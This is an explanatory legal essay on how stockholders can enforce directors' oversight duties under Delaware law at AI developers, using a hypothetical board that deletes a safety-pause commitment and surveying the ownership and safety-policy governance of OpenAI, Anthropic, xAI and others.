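# Stockholder Enforcement of Oversight Duties at Privately Held AI Developers

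## What is the oversight duty, and how do stockholders enforce it?

The oversight duty in American corporate law requires a company's directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, and to respond to the warnings it produces. Lawyers often call it the Caremark duty, after the 1996 Delaware decision that gave the rule its modern form. An AI developer's safety framework is its written policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do when a risk reaches a threshold. If a board weakens that policy, stockholders are the main private parties who can hold the directors to their duty. They can ask to see company records and sue on the company's behalf.

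### Boards, stockholders and Delaware law

A corporation is a legal person with its own property and debts. Stockholders are the people and funds that own its shares, which they bought or received as pay. A share usually carries a claim on the company's value and a vote, which stockholders use mainly to elect a board of directors.

A corporation's board runs the company, not its stockholders. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the "business and affairs" of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the charter (the founding document that the company files with the state) provides otherwise. The directors hire executives for the daily work and keep the large decisions. Stockholders generally cannot overrule those decisions, but they can replace the directors, since holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director with or without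 cause. But a charter may give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause, so a person can own much of a company and have little say over who sits on its board.

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Founders, employees and a limited number of investors hold the stock, often under contracts that restrict resale. The company generally does not have to publish the annual and quarterly reports that US securities law requires of listed companies, so a small stockholder may know little more than the public does about what the board has decided.

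The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. American courts have followed this rule, called the internal affairs doctrine, since the 1860s, and it covers relations among a corporation, its directors, its officers and its stockholders. If a company has its laboratories in San Francisco but is incorporated in Delaware, a California court would normally apply Delaware law to a dispute over its directors' duties. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a Harvard Law Review note, reports that 67 percent of Fortune 500 companies and two million entities in total have chosen Delaware, and that most of the corporations among them have their headquarters in another state.

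The internal affairs doctrine does not cover protections for employees and creditors, which developed under federal law and the law of the states where companies operate. The US Supreme Court has also declined to give the doctrine constitutional status, and *Dormancy and Delaware* argues that other states may gain more room to regulate the governance of Delaware companies. For now, every state follows some version of the doctrine, and it clearly covers directors' duties to the company and its stockholders.

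### Care, loyalty and oversight

Directors' duties are fiduciary, which means that directors have power over other people's money and must use it for those people's benefit. Delaware law divides these duties into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and almost everything about a lawsuit against directors depends on which of the two a stockholder can invoke.

The duty of care requires directors, when making decisions, to inform themselves of the material facts and read critically what management gives them. The standard is forgiving because courts look for gross negligence, which *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's, to break the law for profit, or to act in bad faith.

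Two protections shield directors from stockholder claims. The first is the business judgment rule, a presumption that courts will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if the directors who made it were informed, acted in good faith and (at least a majority of them) had no conflicting interest. The second is exculpation. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware statute lets a company use its charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. A stockholder of such a company could prove that the board was grossly careless and still collect nothing from the directors personally. A charter cannot free directors from paying damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

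The oversight duty concerns what directors fail to monitor, and Delaware treats it as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, either by never trying to set up a monitoring system or by consciously ignoring the one they had. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Pierluigi Matera on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the doctrine as one "of loyalty, not care". Exculpation therefore does not cover an oversight claim, so the directors' own money is at stake. But the stockholder has to show something about the directors' state of mind, and proof that they monitored badly is not enough.

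In a 2023 case about Walmart, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, remarked that "sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions." Shapira (2024) quotes this line in *Conceptualizing Caremark* and explains that judges instead infer intent from outward evidence, such as how central the risk was to the business and how clearly earlier warnings pointed to the later harm. For decades, bad faith was so hard to plead that courts routinely dismissed oversight suits, and commentators called the doctrine a "toothless tiger". That changed over the past several years, and oversight suits have since followed Boeing's 737 MAX crashes and Facebook's privacy violations, among others. Shapira attributes the change to courts becoming more willing to examine what boards had done and to let stockholders see internal documents before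 suing.

### Whose claim is it?

When directors fail at oversight, the company is usually harmed first, through fines, legal settlements and lost customers. The claim against the directors therefore belongs to the company, and a stockholder who brings it sues on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. In a direct suit, the stockholder sues over its own injury, for instance because the company denied it a vote that the charter promised.

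Delaware courts decide whether a stockholder's claim is direct or derivative by asking who suffered the harm, the company or the suing stockholders individually, and who would receive the recovery. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Overrules Prior Precedent Regarding Stockholder Dilution Claims* quotes this test from the state's case law.

Whether a claim is direct or derivative can decide a case before the court reaches the merits. In *Brookfield Asset Management, Inc. v. Rosson* (2021), former minority stockholders complained that their company had sold new shares to its controlling stockholder for too little. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the claim was derivative because the company had suffered the harm when it was underpaid for its stock. A derivative plaintiff who stops being a stockholder loses the right to sue, and these plaintiffs no longer owned shares, so their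 case ended. Any money from a derivative suit goes to the company, and a plaintiff gains only to the extent that its own shares rise in value.

Every country's corporate law imposes some duties on directors, but few countries rely this much on stockholders to enforce them. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* points out that most jurisdictions severely limit suits to enforce these duties and rely on other means, such as outright prohibitions and stockholder approval requirements.

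In a derivative suit against directors, a stockholder asserts a claim that belongs to the company. The board controls the company's legal claims, but this one is against the board's own members. Under Delaware's demand requirement, a stockholder must ask the board to bring the case before suing, unless the stockholder can plead specific facts showing that asking would be pointless, which is called demand futility. According to Seitz and Sirkin's *The Demand Review Committee*, demand is futile when a majority of the directors have a personal interest in the matter, depend on someone who does, or face a substantial risk of personal liability.

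Stockholders rarely ask the board to sue, because asking concedes that the board can judge the request impartially, and courts then defer to a refusal under the business judgment rule. Seitz and Sirkin found only two published Delaware decisions in which a plaintiff survived a motion to dismiss by arguing that a board had wrongly refused, and both involved egregious facts. Nearly all plaintiffs instead plead that asking would be futile, which requires specific facts about what the directors knew and whom they depend on.

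### From suspicion to discovery

Those facts mostly sit in the company's files. The normal way to get at them in a lawsuit is discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. But discovery ordinarily comes only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and the complaint needs the facts in order to survive. Stockholders get around this with an inspection demand, a sworn written request to see company records under Section 220 of the Delaware statute. (It is separate from the demand that a board bring a lawsuit, despite the shared word.) The usual order is then:

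1. something makes a stockholder suspect wrongdoing;
2. the stockholder serves an inspection demand and, if the company refuses, sues for the records;
3. the stockholder files a derivative complaint built on what the records contain;
4. the directors move to dismiss, arguing that demand was not futile and usually also that the complaint states no valid claim;
5. if the motion fails, the case goes on to discovery, and then to settlement or trial.

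The opioid case against AmerisourceBergen went through most of this sequence. The company was among the largest opioid distributors in the United States. In 2007, federal drug regulators suspended its license at a Florida distribution center for weak controls on suspicious orders. By 2019, two congressional investigations had faulted its monitoring, and the attorneys general of forty-one states had subpoenaed or sued it. Its legal costs would eventually exceed $1 billion. In May 2019, two stockholders, a county pension fund and a Teamsters health plan, asked for thirteen categories of board materials. The company rejected the request outright, and in July the funds sued for the records.

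The Delaware Supreme Court's *AmerisourceBergen Corp. v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020) restated the test for a stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing. The stockholder must show a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which the court called the lowest possible burden of proof. Merely disagreeing with a business decision does not meet that burden. The company argued that the stockholder funds also had to show wrongdoing they could sue over, but the court declined to require that in every case. The funds won in the Court of Chancery in January 2020 and on appeal that December.

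The funds filed their derivative complaint on December 30, 2021, supported by thousands of pages of internal documents, according to their lawyers at Kessler Topaz (2025). A year later the Court of Chancery dismissed it, relying on a related federal court decision. *Delaware High Court Gives Investors Another Shot* (Reynolds, 2023) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in December 2023. The case eventually settled for $111.25 million. The appeal revived the suit more than four and a half years after the inspection demand. These stockholders had also started with an unusual amount of public evidence, since their suspicion rested on published government reports.

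Delaware does not strictly require stockholders to inspect a company's records before suing. Charles King, a stockholder of the payment-terminal maker VeriFone, sued its directors in a California federal court eleven days after the company announced that it had overstated its earnings. The court dismissed his complaint because it lacked specific facts, and suggested that he use Section 220. When VeriFone withheld the report of its internal investigation, King went to the Court of Chancery, which rejected his claim because he had sued before seeking to inspect. In *King v. VeriFone Holdings, Inc.* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed, holding that suing first is "ill-advised" but does not forfeit the right to inspect. By then the California court had dismissed his amended complaint with prejudice.

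Disney stockholders also lost at first, because their complaint challenging the severance package of the company's president lacked detail. But they then inspected the company's records and filed a new complaint, which survived because of what the records showed about the board's lack of oversight. *Realigning Stockholder Inspection Rights* (2022) says inspection has become "all but a requirement for most successful derivative actions".

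Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which Delaware's governor signed on March 25, 2025, narrowed the records that stockholders can ordinarily inspect under Section 220 and rewrote Section 144 to shield certain transactions involving directors, officers or controlling stockholders from challenge (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures*, 2025).

### The running example

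The running example is an invented AI developer, a private Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The developer has 1 billion shares worth $500 each, for a total value of $500 billion.

In its safety framework, the company promises to pause training a model if tests show that the model has reached a stated risk threshold. The board votes to delete that promise. Two weeks later, the company signs a large contract with a strategic investor, a business that owns stock in the company and also deals with it commercially.

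| Stockholder | Shares | Percentage of stock | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investor | 140 million | 14% | $70 billion |
| Fund A | 15 million | 1.5% | $7.5 billion |
| Fund B | 9 million | 0.9% | $4.5 billion |
| Former employee | 100,000 | 0.01% | $50 million |

Other holders own the rest. The strategic investor designates one director. A purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim and not to enrich any beneficiary, elects most of the other directors, giving it a majority of the board. The trust has no economic stake in the company.

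## Who owns the private AI developers, and who approves their safety policies?

At the leading AI developers, the largest owners mostly do not choose the board. Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the nonprofit that appoints all of OpenAI's directors. Amazon owns more of Anthropic than the company's seven founders combined, but has no vote there. Two of the five companies below stopped being private in 2026. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and xAI became part of SpaceX, which listed in June.

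| Developer | State and legal form | Main holders | Who elects the board | Listing status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC | October 2025: Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%. April 2026 (estimates): about 23% and 22% | OpenAI Foundation | Filed confidentially in June 2026; plans to list in the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | November 2026: Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven co-founders 12.6% | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; a general vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, elects three | Nasdaq, since November 19, 2026 |
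| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation, since February 2026; a Nevada corporation before that | Before the merger, Elon Musk had about 42% of SpaceX | SpaceX's stockholders; before the merger, Musk had about 79% of the votes | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Corporation | Percentages not public | Not public | Private at its April 2025 funding round |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Percentages not public | Not public, but founder Mira Murati reportedly has a deciding vote on the board | Private at its July 2025 funding round |

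### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. By OpenAI's figures, the Foundation then held about 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove any of them at any time, so its control does not depend on how much stock it owns.

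That stake has since shrunk as a percentage because OpenAI has sold a great deal of new stock. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion of the $122 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. The $852 billion valuation includes the new money, so the new shares make up 122/852, or 14.3 percent, of the company, and an earlier holder that bought none of them keeps 85.7 percent of its old percentage. If neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any, the Foundation went from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent, and Microsoft from 27 percent to about 23.1 percent.

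The true figures could differ by a percentage point or two. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that money, the Foundation would have about 23.2 percent. New shares for employees would lower its percentage. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* valued the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion after the new investment, which is at least 21 percent of $852 billion. The Foundation can also gain shares, because at the end of 2025 it held rights to further OpenAI stock worth about $26.8 billion, on top of $140.2 billion in equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

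The same arithmetic gives Nvidia about 3.5 percent for its $30 billion. Amazon would have about 5.9 percent if it paid in full, but only about 1.8 percent for the $15 billion without conditions. SoftBank's total is harder to work out because it owned OpenAI stock before the round. The VC Corner, a newsletter, described a leaked ownership table that lists SoftBank at 11.75 percent and chief executive Sam Altman at zero. But the table is labeled as estimated, reconstructed and not an official disclosure, so the SoftBank figure is only a rough guide.

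OpenAI is still private, but it confidentially filed IPO paperwork with US regulators in June 2026 (Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). A confidential filing stays out of public view until shortly before the company markets its shares, so outsiders cannot yet read an account of OpenAI's ownership as detailed as the one Anthropic has published. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson (2026), *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

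EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrows the date of OpenAI's IPO to the first half of 2027. OpenAI was also seeking up to $20 billion more from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. A sale on those terms would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point.

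### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now become a stockholder. Very few of the new stockholders' votes will matter, though, because Anthropic has five classes of common stock that separate votes from money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that it filed on October 26, sets them out:

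| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
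| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its purpose is to help ensure that the company balances its goals as a PBC. The trust elects four of the seven directors, a right it has had since February 2026, when Anthropic was still private (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). One of those four seats needs an additional approval. The general vote fills the other three seats. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so they can fill all three without the other stockholders' support.

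Zinner explains that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Stockholders have no part in this. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

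It is unclear how independent the trust would be in a dispute over safety. Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, disagrees in part, calling the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On AI safety, the four careers above fit Mowshowitz's description better than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust keeps its board majority only as long as those two groups allow it.

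The founders' control also has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, it is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, they keep the vote even if they sell or give away their other stock. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. Together they owned 12.6 percent of the company at the time of the listing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

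Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors. That status does not settle whether the founders or the trust are controlling stockholders under Delaware's SB 21. In the filing, Anthropic warned Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

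Anthropic's largest outside holders, Amazon with 14.6 percent and Google with 13.4 percent, have no vote because all their shares are Class N stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that could raise its share to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but an ownership cap, which Amazon chose not to waive for the listing, restricts conversion. On the day of the listing, Google and six other technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, were also buying $26 billion of new Class N shares in a private sale.

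These investors also do business with Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that having the same companies as investors, customers, distributors and competitors creates conflicts of interest. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. These arrangements contain no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to press for a change in safety policy.

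Amazon is therefore a useful comparison for the strategic investor in the running example, which has 14 percent of the stock and a large contract. But unlike Amazon, which has no vote to elect a director, that investor designates one.

### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to a PBC. The company had given up that status by May 2024, and in March 2025 it merged with the social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026, so xAI's stockholders became SpaceX stockholders. SpaceX went public that June and raised $75 billion.

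As a result, a stockholder who objects to a change in xAI's safety policy now owns part of SpaceX, a listed rocket, satellite and AI company. SpaceX's directors owe their duties under Texas law, because the company moved its incorporation there from Delaware in 2024. Filings with the Federal Communications Commission before the merger showed that Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes. The merger and the public offering have since changed the share count, so those percentages describe only his holdings before the merger.

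Much less is public about the two younger companies. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024, and investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and it raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Neither company has to publish a list of its stockholders. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If that is still right, she could approve a new safety policy over the objections of every other director. The first thing for a stockholder of either company to check would be its state of incorporation.

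### Who must approve a change

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days and to justify it. The law does not require a board vote, so each company decides who gives final approval.

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board does not need the trustees' consent, so they cannot block a change under this rule. Their main power is to remove the four directors they elect. To stop a change, they would probably have to use that power before the board votes, or else rely on new directors to reverse the decision.

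At OpenAI, management decides whether to change the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, an internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A Safety and Security Committee of directors oversees the process and can demand information, and the board can reverse management's decision.

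Since the October 2025 restructuring, that committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation rather than OpenAI Group, under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It can order OpenAI to hold back a model. The directors who follow safety most closely therefore sit on the board of a nonprofit, which has no stockholders. OpenAI Group's directors have their own safety duties, including a requirement to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, but they may never have voted on the framework.

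xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 also works mainly through management. It makes designated employees, whom it calls risk owners, responsible for particular risks. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had published no comparable framework by the end of 2025.

The board vote in the running example therefore resembles Anthropic's procedure. At OpenAI, an executive could delete the same promise without a board vote. A stockholder would then have no board decision to challenge, and would have to ask what the directors knew about the change and whether they acted on it.

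### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic has already made a change much like the one in the running example. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model past a threshold until it had matching safeguards, and to pause if it had to. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, withdrew that promise in its general form.

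The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strongest safeguards are now in the second group. According to TIME, Anthropic still committed to delaying development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commitment doesn't cover cases where the risk is just as high but a competitor is level or ahead. Anthropic also added commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, get outside review of some of these reports, and publish a roadmap of safety goals.

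Anthropic gave three main reasons. It often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped when it wrote the first version. And one company probably could not achieve some safeguards for more advanced models alone, such as security strong enough to stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead.

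TIME's headline described the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had read an early draft. Painter welcomed the plans for more public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The new reports partly address this concern by letting outsiders see more of Anthropic's reasoning, but unlike the old pledge, they do not commit the company to stop.

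Under the rule then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose this revision, and the board had to approve it after consulting the trust. The trust gained its right to elect four directors in the same month, so its choices may not have held a majority on the board when it voted. Anthropic's position had not changed by the time it filed to go public. Mowshowitz read the October filing and concluded that Anthropic would not slow AI development on its own and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

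## Who could bring a derivative suit, and who would have reason to?

In principle, anyone who owned stock in the running example's developer when its board voted could bring a derivative suit over the deleted promise, but very few would have a financial reason to. A plaintiff must have owned stock at the required times and must show that the board is too conflicted to decide whether to sue.

### Owning stock at the right times

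Section 327 of the Delaware Code requires a derivative plaintiff to state that it was a stockholder at the time of the transaction it complains about, or that it later received the stock by operation of law, for instance through inheritance. The rule keeps people from buying shares in order to sue over a past wrong. Any number of shares is enough, according to H2O's *DGCL § 327*, a page in an open-access casebook, so the former employee with 0.01 percent can meet the requirement just as the strategic investor with 14 percent can. (Suits to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement are an exception, because Section 367 sets a 2 percent threshold at private companies.) Section 327 doesn't mention voting rights, so nonvoting stock like Amazon's in Anthropic should also qualify.

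Someone who bought shares a week after the board's vote could not bring a derivative suit over that vote, even if the harm continued after the purchase. In *Desimone v. Barrows*, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to recognize a "continuing wrong" exception and barred a stockholder from challenging option grants the company made before he bought shares. A late buyer could presumably still sue over a later wrong, such as the board ignoring a new warning.

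This rule shuts out most people who buy in a public listing. Stockholders of SmileDirectClub complained that the company had paid too much in insider transactions tied to its IPO, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their suit for lack of standing. Likewise, people who first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 cannot sue over the revision to its safety framework that took effect in February 2026. Employees and investors who held shares in February and still own some meet the ownership rule.

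A plaintiff must also remain a stockholder until the lawsuit ends. The plaintiffs in *Brookfield* lost under this continuous ownership rule, which is judge-made law, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in a case about the Harris family's company. A stockholder who sells may lose the claim even if a contract preserves it. The founders of one company expressly preserved their claims against a venture fund, WR Capital, in a settlement with the company, but they also sold their shares back to it. The court held that the fiduciary claims had transferred with the shares, according to McCarter & English's *Court of Chancery Holds That Sale of Shares Transfers Fiduciary Duty Claims*.

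A merger can end a stockholder's derivative claim even if the stockholder never chose to sell. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lewis v. Anderson*, Harry Lewis was suing the former management of the oil company Conoco on its behalf when Conoco merged with a subsidiary of Du Pont. He lost his standing, and the claim passed to the new Conoco and its only stockholder, Du Pont. In *Lewis v. Ward*, which followed the mining company Kinross's takeover of Amax Gold, the same court held that the rule applies even when the stockholder receives shares in the buyer. The rule also applies to private companies. Potter Anderson's *Feldman v. Cutaia* describes a co-founder who lost standing to challenge a grant of stock options when his company merged.

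Delaware recognizes two exceptions, one for a fraudulent merger whose only purpose was to take away stockholders' right to sue and one for a reorganization that leaves their ownership of the business unchanged. The Delaware Supreme Court kept the fraud exception narrow in 2013 by holding that stockholders cannot use it just by alleging that the fraud they were suing over had made the merger necessary.

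Former stockholders have two other routes. Those who now own stock in the buyer can try a double derivative suit, which asserts the subsidiary's claim through its new parent. Merrill Lynch stockholders recast their cases this way after Bank of America bought the firm, which led to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Lambrecht v. O'Neal*. Former stockholders can also challenge the merger. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), early venture investors argued that the sale of their company had eliminated claims against its directors and that the price included nothing for them, and the Delaware Court of Chancery let that challenge proceed. Otherwise, whoever buys an AI developer also acquires its claims against its former directors and can drop them.

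### Options, convertible notes and investment vehicles

Many people with money at stake in an AI developer own no stock in it. In *Simons v. Cogan* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that owning a convertible debenture, a bond that can be exchanged for stock, does not make someone a stockholder to whom directors owe fiduciary duties. The Delaware Court of Chancery also dismissed a fiduciary claim by an investor that held warrants, which are rights to buy stock at a set price.

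An employee who held only unexercised options on the day of the vote would have no derivative claim. Exercising them the next week would not help, because standing under Section 327 depends on stock ownership at the time of the transaction. Amazon's convertible notes don't give it standing to sue on Anthropic's behalf either, but it doesn't need them for that because it also owns shares.

Investors who hold their stock through someone else may be able to sue, depending on how they hold it. A broker often holds shares in its own name for a customer, who is called the beneficial owner. In *Saks v. Gamble* (1955), Chancellor Seitz treated beneficial ownership as enough to satisfy Section 327. But people often invest in private AI developers through a special purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that exists to hold the shares. The vehicle is then the stockholder, and its investors own only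 part of the vehicle.

The Court of Chancery applied this distinction in *SDF Funding v. Fry* (2022), even though one person owned the vehicles. An investor had bought shares in a company in 1999 through a limited liability company (LLC), which transferred them to a second LLC in March 2015. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Contemporaneous Ownership Requirement* reports that the court rejected the claims over conduct before the transfer. The investor asked the court to "look through" the LLCs to their sole owner, but it declined (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022). Courts can grant "equitable standing" to prevent a complete failure of justice, but Morris James' *Chancery Declines to Grant Equitable Standing When Other Stockholders Had Standing* explains that the court refused because other stockholders could have sued. An investor who owns a small part of a vehicle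 has an even weaker case for suing alone, and would normally have to persuade the vehicle's manager to sue.

### When can a stockholder sue without asking the board?

A stockholder who meets the ownership rules must still show demand futility. The Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) set the current test, which asks three questions about each director on the board that would consider the demand:

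1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Is the director beholden to another person who gained in that way or who runs the same risk of liability?

If the facts in the complaint support at least one yes for at least half of the directors, the stockholder can sue without asking.

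The case came out of a 2016 plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his Facebook stock while keeping control of the company. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defense and paid the stockholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then sued derivatively to recover that money for the company. Facebook had nine directors, so the fund needed to disqualify five. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three, including Zuckerberg, but the fund failed to disqualify two more.

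Delaware courts tolerate considerable closeness between directors. Peter Thiel was an early investor in Facebook and, according to the complaint, Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor. The complaint alleged that Thiel's venture firm got "good deal flow" from its association with Facebook, but it did not identify any deals. Reed Hastings ran Netflix, which bought advertising from Facebook, but the complaint did not show that these purchases mattered much to Netflix. The court found neither man beholden to Zuckerberg and added that a director may believe in good faith that founder control is good for a company.

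The court also held that a claim of carelessness does not make demand futile if the charter exculpates directors for it. Such a claim cannot cost the directors any money, so it gives them no personal reason to block a suit.

SB 21 has since made demand futility harder to show at listed companies. Section 144 of the Delaware Code now presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found the director independent under the stock exchange's rules. A plaintiff can rebut this only with "substantial and particularized facts". Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, report that the Court of Chancery first applied this presumption to demand futility on June 15, 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*, where a stockholder challenged a $50 million stock grant to a company's founder and chairman. The directors' shared board seats,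 investments and other business ties with the founder were not enough to rebut the presumption. Part of the suit survived, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026).

Private companies do not get this presumption. A stockholder of the developer in the running example would face only the ordinary test, while Anthropic's directors may now have the stronger protection. In this one respect, it is easier to sue the directors of a private AI developer than those of a listed one.

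### Counting votes on the running example's board

Suppose the developer has seven directors. The trust elects four, the strategic investor designates one, and the other two are the chief executive and an outsider. A plaintiff must disqualify at least half the board, which here means four directors, so at least one of them must be a director the trust elected. The same is true for a board of any size if the trust elects a majority, because the remaining directors are fewer than half.

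**The investor's designee** is the easiest to challenge. If the designee works for the strategic investor, that job is a strong reason to doubt the designee's independence. The plaintiff would also have to show that the investor gained something from the deletion. The investor's large contract, signed two weeks later, suggests that it did, but a court would want more than the dates, such as an email in which the investor made the contract conditional on dropping the pause promise. The designation itself proves little, because under Section 144 nominating or electing a director is not, on its own, evidence of a conflict over a transaction in which the nominator has an interest.

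The chief executive may own a great deal of stock, but all stockholders benefit when its value rises. A bonus for releasing a model by a certain date would be different, because the deletion would make that payment more likely and other stockholders would not share in it. The outside director's position would depend on any ties to the investor or the chief executive.

**The trust's four directors** were elected by a body with no economic stake in the company. Even if they would do whatever the trustees wanted, that would not disqualify them, because the trust received no material personal benefit. The plaintiff would need another ground for disqualification, such as one of these directors doing paid work for the strategic investor.

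The more promising approach is to plead that the directors acted in bad faith. Specific facts showing this would put every director who took part, including the trust's four, at risk of liability despite exculpation. The stockholder would have to make much of its case on the merits to get past the demand requirement. It would also have to file before the board changes much, because the court assesses whether demand is futile based on the directors in office when the plaintiff sues. If the trust replaced its four directors between the vote and the suit, the new ones would face no liability for the vote, and demand would probably no longer be futile.

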